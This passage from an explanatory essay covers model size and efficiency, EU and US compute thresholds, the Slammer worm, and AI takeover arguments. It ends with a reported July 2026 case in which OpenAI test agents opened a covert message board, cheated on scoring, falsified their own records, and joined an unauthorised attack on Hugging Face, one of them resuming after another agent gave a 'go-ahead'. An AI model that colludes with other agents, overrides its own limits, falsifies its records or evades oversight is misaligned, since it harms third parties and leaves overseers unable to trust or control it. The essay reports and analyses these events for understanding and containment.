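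The gain was larger on harder problems, even when the table's figures are used. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and this rise was about two thirds of the improvement from retraining all 7.6 billion parameters.

Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and learned only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. The 26 bytes are like the match, and the 15 gigabytes of existing parameters are like the forest. In their experiments, larger models needed smaller changes to approach their best performance, and very small changes barely helped the smallest models.

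The result also depends on the model's earlier training. With 100 adjustable numbers in the update, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74 percent on GSM8K, while a Llama model of similar size reached 60 percent. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Either way, the size of an update does not show how much it will change what a model can do.

### How fast the required size is falling

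In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability models have per parameter. They trained a family of reference models and estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores. The given model's capability density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 4.

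Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) quotes a more recent figure of about 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows almost elevenfold in a year and more than a thousandfold in three. Yet Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, which is only a tenfold improvement in about three years.

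The way Xiao's group defined density could explain part of this difference. Their calculation assumes that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, but developers now train small models on much more text. By Hoffmann's formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as an 82-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be about 10 without any improvement in method, because its developer used more computation to train it. Xiao's group also notes that the growth rate depends on the tests and reference models chosen.

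Estimates of algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem by measuring how much training compute a given result requires. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this amount halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so efficiency improves about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that estimates from different sources differ by a factor of ten and finds that this is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research can amplify itself.

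The gain from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the model. Ho's group estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed. Even after adding estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Developers of small models have therefore gained much less than 22,000-fold from better algorithms, and laboratories that can afford the largest training runs benefit most.

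### What still takes size

Efficiency gains have done little to increase the number of facts a model can remember. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts nobody could work out by reasoning, from well-known places to the founding years of obscure institutions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

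If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on this test. Li found a gain of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A 7-million-parameter network could therefore hold at most about 3.5 megabytes of facts, however it was trained.

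Li accepts that developers can fit reasoning and other procedures into fewer and fewer parameters. A small model that can search the internet also needs to remember fewer facts, but it still has to know enough to search for the right thing. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI systems' reasoning still depended heavily on what they had learned about a subject.

The largest companies' systems still get the best scores across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues' tiny model scored 8.3 percent, and they cite 16.0 percent for URM. Astra can also write software and answer questions in ordinary language. Because OpenAI and its main competitors do not publish parameter counts, this comparison does not show how much of Astra's lead comes from size rather than from better data, more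 training or more computation per answer.

Many capable small models also get some of their ability from a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with DeepSeek R1. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47 percent.

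The parameter count of a distilled model therefore leaves out much of what went into it, because somebody had to train the large model first, just as somebody had to stand the dominoes on end. Distillation can also involve losses. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with compressed versions, made by distillation or by removing parameters, and found that the compressed versions usually had a lower density.

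A small model's size is therefore a better guide to how much it remembers than to how well it reasons, and a very poor guide to how well it performs a narrow task that the developer has trained it for. Testing the model on the task is more reliable, as long as the tester gives it as much computation as a determined user would.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments want to identify which models deserve attention before anyone can test them, and several use training compute to do so. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

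California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

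A model can exceed one threshold but not the other. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half of California's.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute thresholds should serve as a first filter, used to select models for closer examination but not to decide what their developers must do. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. A threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, because they cannot afford enough compute to reach it. Scaling laws give some reason to expect that the models above the threshold will include the most broadly capable ones.

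Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. The efficiency estimates support her claim that it changes quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 28 months. Given the range Ho's group reported, that drop could take anywhere from 15 months to four years.

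A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months, so a threshold that at first covered only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones too.

Some capable systems fall far below the thresholds. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained for about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Even at their full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 10²¹ FLOP in that time, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. A puzzle solver poses no obvious danger, but a similarly specialised model for designing toxins might be dangerous. The thresholds also don't count the computation people spend on a model after its release, which can change the model's score as much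 as Poetiq's software did.

Distillation and small modifications are harder cases. The EU Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, and that data would include a large model's outputs. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a separate rule for distilled models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a company could make a change like Morris's with far less.

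The rules are still changing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. In New York, developers must register from November 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to reports by WXXI News and Mondaq. California requires its Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

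The EU has the most direct remedy for models that its threshold misclassifies. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its capabilities or its number of users. The Commission's power is useful only if somebody tests the models below the threshold, but the Act requires developers to test for systemic risks only in models already classified as posing them.

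## From capability to effect: copies, speed and spread in software

A program's effect on the world depends on where it runs and how many copies of it run, and testing a single copy shows neither. For example, a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine over a network, can be too simple to do anything impressive on one computer and still disrupt services in many countries.

### The Slammer worm

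The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, was 376 bytes long, about a twentieth of the space needed to store the SARS-CoV-2 genome. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. It describes this count as a minimum, because some infected machines never contacted the parts of the internet that the researchers were monitoring.

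In the first minute, the number of machines infected by the worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, or just over sixteen doublings. It actually took about ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

The doubling time depended on the number of vulnerable machines on the internet as well as on the program. Each copy sent itself to random addresses, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, a copy would reach one about once in every 57,000 attempts, or every 14 seconds. Infections would then double about every 10 seconds, close to the measured figure. If half as many machines had run the flawed software, infections by the same 376-byte program would have taken twice as long to double.

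An infected machine kept sending out copies until somebody restarted or disconnected it, so R depended on how quickly people reacted. At the measured doubling time, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. To keep R below 1, administrators would have had to restart or disconnect each one within 12 seconds on average, which nobody could do by hand.

The worm slowed because it ran short of both network capacity and new machines to infect. After about three minutes, it levelled off at about 55 million infection attempts a second. Fewer than 14,000 copies could have produced that many at the early rate, but the later copies had to share the same connections. Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003) describes the worm as choking on its own traffic.

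Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. A patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier protected the machines whose owners had installed it. According to IT World Canada, cleaning up was fairly easy, because administrators only had to restart the server and then patch it or close off the worm's way in.

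Slammer led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures by overloading networks and database servers, even though it contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything.

An earlier worm, Code Red, was about ten times as long as Slammer, and the number of machines it infected doubled only every 37 minutes. Yet it infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, nearly five times Slammer's known total. Slammer spread faster because it was small enough to fit in a single packet of data, but the number of machines with the flaw it exploited limited how far each worm could spread.

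### How many copies of an AI could run

A trained AI model is also a file, and a company that has spent months training one can copy it in minutes or hours. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many copies could run at once. He imagines an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely, and assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.

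Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of running time. The developer could therefore use the computing power used for training to run several hundred million copies of the AI for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that so many skilled workers would be a threat if they cooperated against humanity, even if none of them was smarter than a person.

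The estimate depends on training taking vastly more computation than use. For today's language models, training on a token takes only about three times as much computation as generating one, so the computation used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens, enough to run about 28,500 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second. This is roughly a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

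Nearly all of this gap comes from his assumption about training. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 at 50 tokens a second takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, not far below his figure for the future AI. But he assumes a training run about 26,000 times as large as Llama's. His conclusion follows if training grows that much while running a model still takes little computation. If running a model also takes more computation, because models reason for longer before they answer, there will be far fewer copies.

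Companies also own more hardware than a single training run needs. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. The copies were as numerous as a large workforce but didn't otherwise resemble one, because they were mostly answering separate requests from customers.

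Smaller models can spread more easily than larger ones. Sending the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model over a 100-megabit connection takes about 21 minutes, and the model can then run on an ordinary laptop. A trillion-parameter model stored in the same way would take almost two days to send and would need a group of specialised chips to run. As developers fit more ability into fewer parameters, capable models will be able to run on more machines.

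### The comparison with early humans

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that an AI would need a whole civilisation behind it to be dangerous. They write that a handful of humans started with nothing on the savannah and eventually built a technological civilisation. A superintelligent AI could do something similar much faster, because it could start with the computers, factories and laboratories people have already built. It would also not have to raise children, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a fully trained AI immediately.

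The comparison is strongest on speed. The human expansion averaged one doubling every 2,500 years, and each new person needed years of care and teaching. The comparison is less convincing on the idea of a handful of founders, because the founding groups that geneticists can estimate numbered in the hundreds or thousands, and settlers relied on skills that much larger populations had developed. An AI would get some of that knowledge from its training data, so this difference does not defeat the argument.

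A greater difference is that early humans could hunt and gather without anyone's permission, while an AI needs chips and electricity that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky answers that AIs could earn money, persuade people to rent servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines, though he calls the details speculative. Someone could also notice any of these steps, and the chance of that grows with the number of copies. If each copy independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies would reveal it is 63 percent.

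Karnofsky thinks a world in which people deliberately run only a few AIs could also be dangerous, because the unused computing power would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that broke into enough servers could then multiply with little competition. Limiting the number of copies would remove many possible triggers but leave the unused computing power in place. However, most servers have owners who pay for them and may notice when somebody else is using them.

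Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on counting copies, because they doubt that one copy of an AI will ever be much like one person. They expect the danger to come mainly from how capable each AI is. Karnofsky's argument requires only human-level ability, so evidence about how large groups of today's AIs behave is more relevant to it.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages for others in a shared service that supplied them with software.

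METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so information and behaviour spread among them rather than copies of the model.

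METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and warns that its analysis may contain errors it missed. By METR's figures, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message, doubling every 31 minutes on average. Over the next three hours the number rose to 76, a doubling time of almost six hours. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

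One message on a shared board can reach everyone who looks, but an agent needed some reason to look. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Many of these tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents most likely to find the board were those that had run out of legitimate options and still had a large computing budget.

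New practices spread unevenly, as infections do. On 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it replies, but none did. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently. This time others began to copy the practice, and by 13 July agents had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages. A method for falsifying parts of an agent's own record reached at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 runs that METR examined, or about 7 percent.

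### A mistake that nobody could check

Some errors on the board disappeared quickly. One agent predicted the next wave of computer restarts from very little evidence; the prediction failed, and others soon rejected it. But several agents hurried their plans because of a similar forecast before anyone could see that it was wrong.

A more wasteful error lasted for days. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, but an agent could find that out only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. Hundreds of agents therefore kept trying to get past a check that did not exist, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

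About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, which probably helps explain why so many made the same mistake. But they had also read a published description of the test that did include the check, and they repeated the conclusion to one another, so a more varied group might have made the same mistake.

Being copies also helped the agents cooperate. METR often saw them understand messages that seemed too abbreviated to follow without more context. A large group of copies can therefore work together easily and still have few members likely to question a shared assumption.

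### Why agents joined the attack

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract information from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. METR used AI to label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were among the most common:

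| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain access that might be useful more generally | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These reasons suggest that much of the jump in participation happened because agents with the same aim learned at about the same time that a new method worked, and most of them drew the same conclusion, much as people in a street open their umbrellas when it rains. The jump resembles one of Granovetter's riots, but this explanation is simpler because it doesn't require agents to have joined because others did. However, METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

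Agents clearly influenced some of each other's decisions. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. These refusals made little difference to the outcome because more than 90 percent of the others participated.

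Training had probably made the agents more receptive to one another. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, and it believes the unauthorised communication developed from that training. Such communication also became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Behaviour could therefore pass from earlier agents to later ones through training, as well as between agents on the board.

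OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the result suggests that the same parameters can be far more or less dangerous depending on the instructions and software used with them.

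### What contained it

Erasing the agents' messages did not stop them for long. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage and accidentally wiped an earlier message board that had existed since May. Tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had built a new board. The impossible tasks and the shared service were still there, so only one agent had to leave a message for a board to start again.

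The attack on Hugging Face weakened at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR could not establish why they stopped, but something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI took longer to respond. Its technical report dates the alert that led to its investigation to 19 July. The next day, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face, stopped the tests and disabled the storage that agents had used for messages. It had locked down the model's parameters by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July.

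These events give some support to the view that humans could simply switch off a dangerous AI. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and could do nothing more once their runs ended. But somebody has to know there is a reason to switch them off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring was running on these tests.

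Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate test of a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain access to OpenAI's systems. Like the grid operators in Ohio, OpenAI had time to intervene but did not clearly understand what was happening.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. At the message board's initial pace, the spread would double about once in that time, so such a rule could have stopped it early. Slammer's initial pace allowed enough time for more than 200 doublings, so the worm would have infected every vulnerable machine long before the deadline. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic, and OpenAI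 says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.
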